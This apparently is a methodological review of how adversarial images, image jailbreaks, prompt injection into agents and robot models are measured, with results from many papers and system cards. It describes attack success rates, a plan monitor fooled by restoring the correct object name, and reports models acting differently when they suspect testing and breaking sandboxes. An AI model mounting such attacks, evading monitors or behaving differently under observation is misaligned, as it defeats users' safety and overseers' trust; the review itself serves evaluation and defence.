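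The prompts also differ. Yuan and colleagues asked for a description of any length, while Wang, Ma and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 20 words, and Jia and colleagues asked for at most 25 words. A short description has room for only the main subject, but a long one might mention both the planted object and parts of the original photograph, leaving the judge to decide how much the extra material matters. The success threshold also varies slightly. Yuan and colleagues require a similarity above 0.5, while Jia and colleagues also accept exactly 0.5, which could add successes if the judge often gives round numbers.

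Outsiders also can't see what a company does to an image before the model receives it. A service may resize or compress the image, which may remove details that an attack depends on. Yuan and colleagues applied three kinds of processing themselves before sending images to the models. The table gives FRA-Attack's success rate on 100 pairs.

| Processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
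|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 43% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 48% | 55% |
| Cropping the edges and enlarging | 83% | 59% | 63% |
| Slight blur | 29% | 3% | 22% |

Slightly blurring the image nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-5.4, while cropping it seems to have helped the attacker. If OpenAI added or removed a similar image-processing step, the measured success rate could change by 40 points without any change to the model. Outsiders would probably attribute the difference to the model.

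This doesn't make blurring a good defence, because the attacker hadn't planned for it and the results don't measure how much worse the models became at reading small text or recognising fine detail in ordinary images. The results show that an attack on a commercial service tests the whole system, including any processing and filters, and that outsiders can't attribute the result to one part of it.

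A company can also update a model without changing its name. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* warns that its success rates may not hold for later versions. It gives the o3 model's release date, 16 April 2025, so readers at least know which version the researchers attacked. To compare two models fairly, researchers need to send both the same images in the same period, with the same prompt and judge. They also need to publish the exact model names, test dates and settings. If they keep the altered images, they can repeat the test after an update, but they would also need new attacks to check whether robustness had really improved.

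### What could an attacker do with a wrong description?

In all four papers, a successful attack makes the model describe something that isn't in the photograph. This could cause harm if, for example, a company used the model to screen uploaded pictures and the attacker made a banned image look harmless. None of the main experiments tests such a system. Wang, Ma and colleagues raise concerns about autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, but their test images are general photographs and they prompt the model for a caption.

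An attacker may also need more precision than these tests require. M-Attack-V2's 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra means the judge considered the descriptions similar enough. Its designers also compared the descriptions with keywords people had chosen for each target. At least half of the keywords appeared in 50% of cases, and all of them appeared in only 20%. Yuan and colleagues state that FRA-Attack isn't designed for screenshots full of text or for line drawings, so its success rates don't apply to a model that reads invoices or web pages.

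In other ways, the published rates may understate the risk, because they leave out wrong descriptions that don't match the attacker's target but could still mislead a user.

An attacker who can use the same service can also test images in advance and keep only those that work. PRAF-Attack takes about 109 seconds to produce an image on one data-centre graphics processor, so 20 candidates would take about 36 minutes. The difference between a 25% and a 55% success rate may therefore matter little to someone who needs only one working image. It matters more when the attacker can't check the result or has to alter one specific image.

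## Does adding an image make a harmful request more likely to succeed?

A user who wants forbidden material can attach an image to the request to try to get past the model's safety training. If the model complies with 40% of such requests, the images aren't necessarily the reason, because it might have complied with many of the same requests as plain text.

### Four versions of the same request

Researchers can isolate the effect of an image by sending each harmful request in four versions and comparing the success rates. The figures in this table are invented and cover two models and 200 requests.

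| What comes with the request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain text) | 35% | 2% |
| A blank image | 36% | 2% |
| An unrelated photograph | 38% | 3% |
| The attack image | 40% | 40% |

The attack image succeeds equally often against both models. Model B refuses nearly every request without it, so the image accounts for nearly all of the attack's success against that model. Model A complies with 35% of the requests as plain text. The attack image raises that rate by 5 points, but an unrelated photograph raises it by 3. The 2-point difference amounts to four requests. Even if no other outcomes changed between the two images, all four would change in the same direction by chance 12.5% of the time.

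The plain-text version is harder to define when the image contains part of the request. Suppose a user asks how to use "this item" and attaches a picture of a weapon. The words alone are harmless, so answering them without the picture isn't a safety failure. A better control is a text-only request that names the weapon. If an attack also disguises the request, for example by splitting it into parts, researchers need a text-only version with the same disguise. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the image or the disguise made the attack succeed.

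### Requests whose text already reveals the harm

In many test collections, the image adds little to the text. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checked four of them by having a judge model label each request as safe or unsafe, first with its image and then without. In SafeBench, the judge labelled 54.8% of requests unsafe with the image, and 54.4% unsafe both with and without it. The gap was under 1 percentage point in all four collections. A model can therefore refuse these requests from the text alone, so a high score doesn't show that it recognises danger in images.

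The gap might also be small because the judge made little use of the images. A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues used only text examples to train LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, and its rate of safe responses on SafeBench rose from 50.6% to 96.4%. Three training methods that used images reached rates between 96.4% and 99.2%.

They then built VLSBench, a collection of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the words are harmless without the picture. One question asks about getting fast results with some equipment, and the picture shows drugs and syringes. On VLSBench, the model trained on text responded safely 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.3% to 35.5% for the versions trained with images. Safe responses included warnings as well as refusals.

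Removing the images from 200 of these pairs raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of safe responses from 16.0% to 29.5%, mostly because its refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%. The rise in refusals is surprising because the words had become no more dangerous. The model may have replied that it couldn't see the picture, and the judge may have counted that as a refusal. Researchers who use a text-only control therefore need to check why a model declined.

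Hu and colleagues also replaced the images with written captions, which is closer to stating the whole request in text. They conclude that models are generally safer with captions than with images. But of the two multimodal models they tested, only Qwen2-VL-7B was safer with captions. Its safe responses rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, while those of InternVL2.5-8B fell from 17.0% to 11.5%.

### Do reasoning models give more harmful answers?

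In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five open reasoning models with the four base models they were built on. They sent the models harmful requests on ten topics, both as plain text and with attack images that contained some of the requests' wording. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

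The reasoning models had an average attack success rate of 59.52%, which is 31.30 points higher than the base models' 28.22%. The paper's abstract instead gives the increase as 37.44%. Fang and colleagues call this loss of safety a "reasoning tax".

Their detailed ratings show how much of the harm came from the images. This table averages the ratings over the ten topics in MM-SafetyBench, one of their two test collections.

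| Model | Plain text | With attack image | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 1.52 | 3.60 | 2.1 |
| R1-OneVision (reasoning) | 3.62 | 4.24 | 0.6 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen (reasoning) | 3.21 | 3.86 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-VL (base) | 1.16 | 3.93 | 2.8 |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL (reasoning) | 3.33 | 4.26 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA with Llama 3 (base) | 1.67 | 3.79 | 2.1 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA (reasoning) | 3.41 | 3.69 | 0.3 |
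| Llama 3.2 Vision (base) | 2.26 | 2.55 | 0.3 |
| Mulberry-Llama (reasoning) | 1.99 | 3.44 | 1.5 |

The attack image makes a large difference for the first three base models. It adds much less for their reasoning versions, because those already give harmful responses to plain text. R1-OneVision scored 3.62 without any image and 4.24 under attack, but its rating had little room to rise because the scale ends at 5.

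The reported "reasoning tax" therefore applies mainly to plain-text requests. Fang and colleagues give the base models an average harm rating of 1.43 in their main comparison, but no base model averaged below 2.5 when the requests came with attack images, so the 1.43 can only describe the plain-text requests. With attack images, Mulberry-LLaVA was slightly less harmful than its base model, and the other two base models in that group were at most 0.6 points safer than their reasoning versions.

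Llama 3.2 Vision shows the reverse pattern. Its reasoning version was slightly safer than the base model on plain text, but its harm rating was 0.9 points higher with attack images. Fang and colleagues suggest the plain-text result might point to a way of preserving safety.

The effect of the image also depends on the topic. Qwen2.5-VL's harm rating for requests about illegal activity rose from 0.04 as plain text to 2.48 with an attack image. For financial advice it rose only from 4.04 to 4.22, because the model already answered those questions without an image. An average over both topics hides this difference. The test didn't include a blank or unrelated image for comparison, so the rise on illegal activity might come partly from adding any picture.

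Fang and colleagues also looked for cases in which harmful reasoning led to a safe answer, using 1,000 requests and three of the reasoning models. They report the share of such cases as 16.9% in the abstract, 16.23% in the introduction and 12.4% in the results. They call this self-correction, but they counted an answer with a harm rating of 3 out of 5 as safe, so reasoning rated 4 followed by an answer rated 3 qualified.

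### Did reasoning or fine-tuning cause the change?

Unlike its base model, each reasoning model has had extra training and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Either difference could make it more harmful, and *SafeMLRM* has no control that separates their effects.

Most of the difference remains when the reasoning is hidden. When Fang and colleagues counted only the final answers, the reasoning models' attack success rate was still 25.89 points above that of the base models. But the reasoning could still have influenced those answers.

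Fine-tuning probably weakens a model's safeguards more than reasoning does. Wang, Xie and colleagues cite earlier findings that instruction tuning can itself damage a model's safety training. In Wu and colleagues' text experiments, changing how long the same model reasoned had little effect on how often it refused harmful requests. The three Mulberry models all reason in a similar style, but on plain text two were much more harmful than their base models and one was slightly safer. If reasoning alone removed a model's safeguards, all three should have become more harmful.

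None of this evidence is conclusive, but a direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could fine-tune a base model on the same questions and answers with the reasoning removed. If it became as harmful as the reasoning model, the training data would be the cause. They could also give the reasoning model an empty chain of thought and ask the base model to reason before answering.

A result from VLSBench has the same problem. LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model, responded safely to 12.3% of the requests, compared with 26.3% for its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision. This suggests that the loss of safety extends to requests that are harmful only because of the image, but not that reasoning caused the loss.

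### Five attacks on newer commercial models

Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test in *PHANTOM*. They merged harmful requests from four existing collections and added 747 on child safety, which they wrote with help from GPT-5.4. After removing near-duplicates, they had 7,826 requests in 10 categories and 55 subcategories. They generated 47,524 attacks from these requests using six open models.

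Gallivanone and colleagues used five kinds of attack. BAP combines an optimised image with reworded text, and IDEATOR uses generated images and reworded text over several turns of conversation. MML, FC Attack and CSDJ put the request's wording inside the image in different ways. For each kind, they drew 20 attacks per subcategory, or 1,100 in total, and sent them to every model. They used a publicly available classifier, Abel-24-HarmClassifier, to label each response as harmful or not.

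| Model | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC Attack | CSDJ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9% | 30.5% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 78.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 37.8% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 77.8% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 74.8% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7% | 26.1% | 14.6% | 67.5% | 78.5% | 45.1% |
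| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 52.6% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 66.2% | 47.5% |

Gallivanone and colleagues conclude that models are still poor at resisting harmful text inside images. The high success rates for FC Attack and CSDJ fit that conclusion, but the researchers didn't test the same requests as plain text or with a blank image. The attacks also disguise or split up the request, which might work without an image. One of the ten categories covers medical, legal and financial advice and similar topics, and a model may well answer a plain question about those. The results let us compare the commercial models on these attacks, but they don't show how much the images contributed.

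### Why did Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differ so much?

Averaged over all five attacks, the success rates against Claude 4.6 and 4.7 differ by less than a point. The BAP results alone would suggest that Claude became far less safe, since that attack's success rate rose from 7.9% to 43.6%, while the MML results alone would suggest a dramatic improvement, from 56.2% to 2.8%. The original results table makes this easy to miss because its columns are categories of harm and its "Average" column covers one attack at a time.

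Both swings are far too large to come from chance alone, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 probably faced different sets of MML attacks, despite the description of one fixed set for all models. With 20 attacks in each subcategory, the first category should contain 80 attacks, so every success rate in it should be a multiple of 1.25%. Opus 4.7's rate is exactly 1.25%, but Opus 4.6's is 71.95%, which no number of successes out of 80 can produce, though 59 out of 82 would. The BAP rates fit the stated design for both models.

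Safeguards outside the model could also explain some of the difference. Commercial services sometimes return an empty reply, probably because a filter has blocked the response, and Gallivanone and colleagues count these as failed attacks. They report that Claude Opus models return many more empty replies than GPT or Gemini, but they don't give the number for each version and attack. BAP succeeded 87 times in 1,100 against Opus 4.6. If, hypothetically, 900 of the 1,100 replies were empty, the success rate among the other 200 would be 43.5%, almost the same as Opus 4.7's. A change in filtering alone could therefore produce the whole rise.

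Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for MML also look as if something changed during the test. The attack succeeded in at most 4.2% of cases in each of the first four categories, but in four of the other six it succeeded in 66% to 94% of cases. No other attack on Gemini shows such a break. A filter or technical fault affecting part of the test is at least as plausible an explanation as the model resisting this attack only on certain topics.

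Different settings could also explain the Claude results. The paper doesn't report how much the models reasoned, which could affect the results. Instructions can matter too. When Hu and colleagues added a safety instruction to LLaVA-1.5-7B's prompt, its rate of safe responses on VLSBench rose from 6.6% to 44.5%. To find the cause, researchers would need to send both Claude versions identical attacks with the same settings, and report empty replies, written refusals and harmful answers separately.

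### Do image jailbreaks work on other models?

Gallivanone and colleagues take their results as clear evidence that attacks made on open models also work on commercial ones. Earlier work had found this very hard to do with optimised images. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They used gradient descent to find images that made a model comply with many harmful requests, then tried the same images on other models.

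The images always worked on the model they were computed for, usually within 500 optimisation steps. They had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the original target. Optimising one image against eight models at once produced an image that worked on all eight but not on any other model.

The exceptions were nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models with the same starting parameters and overlapping training data, and optimised an image to attack one of them. The other three had harm scores of about 15% with the unoptimised starting image and between 40% and 60% with the optimised one. The model attacked directly scored about 87.5%. Optimising an image against eight very similar models brought the score on most targets close to the maximum.

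Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image to attack a model, then continued training the model. The image still produced a harm score of about 40% afterwards. But the starting image, which had not been optimised and serves here as the unrelated-image control, produced a score of about 30% on the same model, so the attack added only about 10 points.

These failures don't necessarily conflict with the success of transfer attacks that make commercial models describe the wrong picture, because the two kinds of attack have different goals. To plant a false description, an attacker needs to change what the encoder detects, and many encoders respond to similar features. A jailbreak also has to make the language model comply, which may depend on how that particular model has learned to use those features. That would explain why a shared encoder wasn't enough.

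Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to achieve transfer despite serious effort, but they don't claim it is impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much better transfer and attributes earlier failures to images that overfitted to the model used to compute them.

*PHANTOM* doesn't settle the disagreement. Three of its attacks rely on words inside the picture, which any model with good text recognition can process, so they don't need to exploit weaknesses specific to one encoder. BAP uses optimised pixels but also rewords the request. To find out whether the pixels transfer, researchers would have to send the reworded text with the original photograph and compare the success rates.

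### Why a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe

An attack succeeds only if the model produces harmful material, so a model that refuses every request or answers every one with nonsense has an attack success rate of 0%.

Hu and colleagues applied textual unlearning, an existing method that uses only text to train a model not to give harmful responses, to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The resulting model responded safely to 99.8% of the requests in SafeBench and 99.5% of those in VLSafe, which were among the best safety scores in the comparison. But it scored zero on two tests of general ability, MME and MM-Vet, because it tended to repeat itself instead of answering.

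Wang, Xie and colleagues address this problem by reporting two measures for the same attacked images: the attack success rate, which is how often they force the model to output a chosen sentence, and the CIDEr score of the model's captions. A good model has a low attack success rate and a high CIDEr score. The table shows both for versions of LLaVA with different adversarial training. ΔLLaVA has the same robust encoder as Δ²LLaVA but no adversarial instruction tuning.

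| Version of LLaVA | CIDEr at 4/255 | Attack success at 4/255 | CIDEr at 16/255 | Attack success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA encoder | 65.2 | 0% | 21.9 | 26.7% |
| FARE encoder | 80.4 | 0% | 8.0 | 65.0% |
| ΔLLaVA | 121.1 | 0% | 18.3 | 55.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 107.8 | 0% | 37.0 | 3.3% |

At 4/255, the attack success rate is 100% for all four versions, but their captions differ widely in quality. The version with the TeCoA encoder often describes things that aren't in the image. At 16/255, it resists the attack better than the FARE version, and Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect this is because it relies less on the image. The TeCoA version also scores worst on unaltered images, so the attack doesn't account for all of the difference in caption quality.

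This experiment used ordinary photographs and forced sentences, so it doesn't show how the models respond to harmful requests. To test that, researchers would need to pair harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones. For example, a model might be given a picture of a kitchen knife with a question about hurting someone, and the same picture with a question about sharpening the knife. Researchers would report how often the model refuses the harmful question and how often it gives a useful answer to the harmless one. Averaging the two into one score would hide the problem again, because a model that always refuses and a model that always complies would both get 50%.

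## How is robustness reported for models that act on what they see?

A model that misreads a picture gives its user a wrong answer. An agent, a model that operates a computer or a robot, also acts on what it sees, and each action affects what it sees next. If it misreads an invoice, it may pay the wrong amount before anyone notices.

A small drop in accuracy per screen can greatly reduce the share of long tasks an agent finishes. Suppose a task requires an agent to read 30 screens correctly. If it reads each one correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will finish 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of its tasks. If an attack lowers its accuracy to 95% per screen, it will finish only 21%. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back, which reduces the loss, but some actions, such as payments, usually can't be undone.

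Agents that use computers typically work from screenshots, so anyone who controls part of the screen can plant an instruction there, for instance in an advert or an email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction, perhaps by forwarding a password.

### What to compare an attacked agent with

An agent that can't finish ordinary tasks may look robust because it never reaches the attack. In an invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and an attacker has planted an instruction on the last page of each task.

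| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished without an attack | 85 | 15 |
| Attacked tasks in which the agent reached the last page | 90 | 20 |
| Attacked tasks in which it obeyed the instruction | 18 | 12 |
| Attack success rate over all tasks | 18% | 12% |
| Attack success rate where it reached the instruction | 20% | 60% |

Agent B has the lower attack success rate over all tasks, but only because it usually gets lost before it reaches the planted instruction. Improving only its navigation could raise the rate to 60%. Researchers therefore need to report how many tasks an agent finishes when it is not under attack, and how often it encountered the planted instruction.

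To measure what a defence contributes, researchers also have to run the same agent without it, on both ordinary and attacked tasks. A filter that stops the agent whenever a page looks suspicious will block many attacks, but it may also block much of the user's work.

Another useful control gives the agent the instruction from the image as plain text. If the agent follows both versions equally often, the problem is how it treats instructions from untrusted sources, and a more robust vision encoder won't help. If it follows only the version in the image, a text filter may have missed the words there.

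The best way to find out whether reasoning helps is to compare an agent with the same agent with its reasoning switched off. If that isn't possible, the non-reasoning agent should finish a similar share of ordinary tasks to the reasoning agent. Otherwise the comparison has the same problem as the one between Agents A and B.

### Does reasoning protect a robot?

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, from July 2026, compares three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't reason before it acts. DeepThinkVLA writes a plan in text. RD-VLA reasons by repeating an internal calculation 12 times. The researchers tested them on 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle of tomato sauce in a basket, with 600 runs per condition. The table shows how often each model finished the task.

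| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Heavy random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One-step attack, 4/255 | 83.8% | 75.0% | 87.7% (transfer) |
| One-step attack, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% (transfer) |
| Ten-step PGD, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step PGD, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

RD-VLA is by far the most fragile, and even random noise makes it fail most of the time. The researchers suspected that each repetition of the model's calculation was magnifying the disturbance, so they tested it with 4, 8 and 12 repetitions. The PGD attack reduced task success to zero every time, and the robot's movements deviated by almost the same amount. More reasoning of this kind made the robot neither more nor less vulnerable. The researchers attribute the fragility to the vision encoder and to the result on which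 the repeated calculation settles.

DeepThinkVLA kept much more of its performance than OpenVLA-OFT did under PGD, but the ranking reversed under the one-step attack, which uses a single gradient. The PGD result could mean that a written plan helps, but the models also differ in size, training data and the component that produces movements, and the study has only one model of each type. The control described earlier, in which DeepThinkVLA acted with an empty chain of thought, used random noise, so it doesn't show whether the plan helps against PGD.

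The attack may also have been weaker against DeepThinkVLA. At 4/255, DeepThinkVLA's success rate was 75.5% after ten steps of PGD, compared with 75.0% after one step. Against OpenVLA-OFT, the extra steps lowered success from 83.8% to 35.2%. Getting no more damage from ten steps than from one is a warning sign that the attack is weak. For the one-step attack, the researchers held the plan for the clean image fixed while computing the perturbation, then had the model generate a new plan for the altered image. If they also held the plan fixed during PGD, the attack did not search for pixels that would corrupt the plan. Regenerating the plan during the attack would test this.

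The researchers also attacked the later stages directly. Replacing the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan with another one lowered task success by about 8 points. The robot still finished most tasks with the wrong object in its plan, so its movements must depend heavily on something other than that name. The researchers then added random noise to the movements, and as the noise grew, success fell from at least 76% to at most 9% for all three models. Reasoning could do little about this noise because it was added after the reasoning had ended.

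A monitor can check a model's written plan against the user's instruction. One such monitor flagged 98.9% of the swapped objects. When the attacker put the correct object's name back into the corrupted plan, it flagged only 5.5%, slightly less than its 6.3% false alarm rate on ordinary runs. It was also poor at detecting altered images, because an altered image shifts the plan and the movements together.

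The researchers then combined this check with one for unusual movements and stopped the robot whenever the combined monitor flagged something. Under PGD at 8/255, DeepThinkVLA finished 49.8% of tasks without the monitor and 42.2% with it. Without an attack, the monitor lowered the completion rate by about 8 points.

The study concludes that no weighting of the two checks raises task success. This was certain in advance, as the researchers acknowledge, because a stopped run counts as a failure and the monitor can't turn a failure into a success. A more useful measure is how many runs the monitor stops that would otherwise have failed. The published totals imply that it stopped about 40% of the runs that would have failed under PGD and 15% of those that would have succeeded. An operator might accept that tradeoff if a failed run could injure someone, but not if the robot would only have to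 try again.

### What happens when several agents share the work?

A mistake can also spread from one agent to another. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (CVPR 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested a system in which a master agent coordinates six specialists in tasks such as object detection and coding. The system answered 5,984 questions about photographs, using one of three methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Plan-and-Solve plans first, and Reflexion has the agents review their own work.

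The researchers attacked the images and questions, the messages and shared memory, or the agents' reasoning. The table shows the share of tasks the system completed.

| Method | No attack | Attack on inputs | Attack on communication | Attack on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 59.0% | 29.5% | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 60.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 27.6% |
| Reflexion | 61.4% | 33.2% | 31.4% | 30.6% |

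The system failed about 40% of the tasks without any attack. Zhou and colleagues calculate attack success only on the tasks it had solved, so these failures don't inflate the rate. The most successful attack inserted misleading steps into the reasoning. It worked on 78.3% of solved tasks when the agents used ReAct and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and on 65.0% with GPT-4o.

They conclude that reasoning is the most fragile part of the system. But writing into an agent's chain of thought requires far more access than supplying a picture. The results show how much damage each attack does once the attacker has the access it requires, but not where an attack is most likely.

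The study also allows a rough comparison between instructions placed in images and in text. With ReAct, instructions in the image succeeded 2.5 to 5.2 points more often than those in the text for all five models tested. With Plan-and-Solve, the text version succeeded 5.8 to 7.0 points more often, also for all five. With Reflexion, the two were within a point of each other. The two attacks may have used different wording, but the consistent reversal suggests that neither form is always more dangerous and that how the agents organise their work also matters.

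Some attacks counted as successful may not have caused the system to make an error. In one example, the original question asks what animal a woman is riding, and the correct answer is an elephant. The attacker edits the picture and changes the question to ask what colour her horse is. The system answers brown, and this counts as a successful attack, although the answer is correct if the edited picture shows a brown horse.

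In 58.8% of failures caused by an attack on the inputs, several agents made the same or compatible mistakes. Agreement between agents that all rely on the same picture therefore isn't independent confirmation. The study includes no single-agent comparison, so it doesn't show whether using several agents makes a system more or less robust.

### What do developers report about planted instructions?

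AI companies publish many of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer that publishes numbers for prompt injection (planted instructions). Most of the detailed figures below are therefore Anthropic's, but a company that publishes less may have an equally robust agent.

The table combines results from an Anthropic post on defending browser agents, press reports on the company's system cards, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Computer use means operating a computer through its graphical interface.

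| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | 1.4% with improved safeguards | 8.0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | 0.43% for Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 57.1% with safeguards | 78.6% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% | 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 |

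The rates measure different things. In the browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but the 1.4% is the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded. An attacker who needs only one success would succeed more often than that. The 57.1% for Opus 4.6 is the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt. Counting only the attacks a model encountered does avoid the problem with Agent B, because an agent gets no credit for failing to reach the attack.

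Results reported "with safeguards" also depend on which safeguards were used. In the browser test, Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also lowered the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, which removed most of the difference between the two models.

None of these rates shows how often the agent finished the user's task. The Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026) also uses OSWorld-Verified, a set of ordinary computer tasks, but a score on separate tasks can't show how much work an agent completes under attack or how much its safeguards interfere with its work.

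For computer use, *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports single-attempt attack success rates of 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 with standard thinking and 17.8% with extended thinking. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate falls from 14.4% to 12.0%, and for Mythos Preview it is about 0.4% in both cases. Extended thinking may therefore help a little, but whatever Anthropic changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had a much larger effect, lowering the rate about fortyfold.

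It is less clear how much the images contributed. According to VentureBeat, an attack that failed against Opus 4.6 in all 200 attempts in a coding environment succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt in a graphical one. Reading instructions from a screen might explain the difference, but so might the agent's task and tools, which also differed. The comparison therefore can't replace a test that presents the same task and instruction both as text and on a screen.

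In July 2026, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios are independent, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would produce this result at least one time in twenty. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview had already failed in only 1 of 148 browser cases, so these two results alone can't show that Opus 5 is more robust. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved.

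Anthropic tested Opus 5 against both planted instructions (prompt injection) and malicious requests from users. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But it refused malicious requests in agent tasks less often than the other models compared. The card also reports an exception, in which Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

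For harmful requests outside agent tasks, the card's summary reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. The summary doesn't separate requests with images from those without. The five attacks that Gallivanone and colleagues tried on commercial models are still more informative about images, even though they had no text-only control.

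### What have outsiders confirmed?

The security firm Gray Swan provides the closest thing to an outside check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's earlier test, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Rates for rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 92%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card includes a later comparison of 14 models, in which the attack success rate after 100 attempts was 4.8% for Mythos Preview with thinking and up to 75.6% for Gemini models.

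These tests put competing models under the same kind of attack, which makes them a better basis for comparison than separate system cards. But Anthropic published the results to describe its own new models, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones. The tests also cover prompt injection in general, so they don't show how well any of the models resists words planted in an image.

Other outside tests had different aims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and Frontier Design tested the model before its release. It also claims that Opus 5.5 resists prompt injection better than Opus 5, but it doesn't attribute that claim to either evaluator. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that both organisations and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind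 Mythos 5.2. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes METR's findings on how well an early version performs research tasks, but these can't confirm a claim about prompt injection.

A result for the underlying model doesn't describe every product built on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two products as one model with different safeguards. To compare them, an outside tester would need to run the same planted instructions against each product and against the model without safeguards, and record how many ordinary tasks each version finishes.

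Realistic test pages matter more as models get better at recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that, among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the quickest to state a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent that ignores a planted instruction because the website looks artificial might follow the same instruction on a real one. Testers could check for this by comparing attack success between runs where the agent's reasoning mentions a test and runs where it doesn't, though an agent may recognise a test without writing that down.
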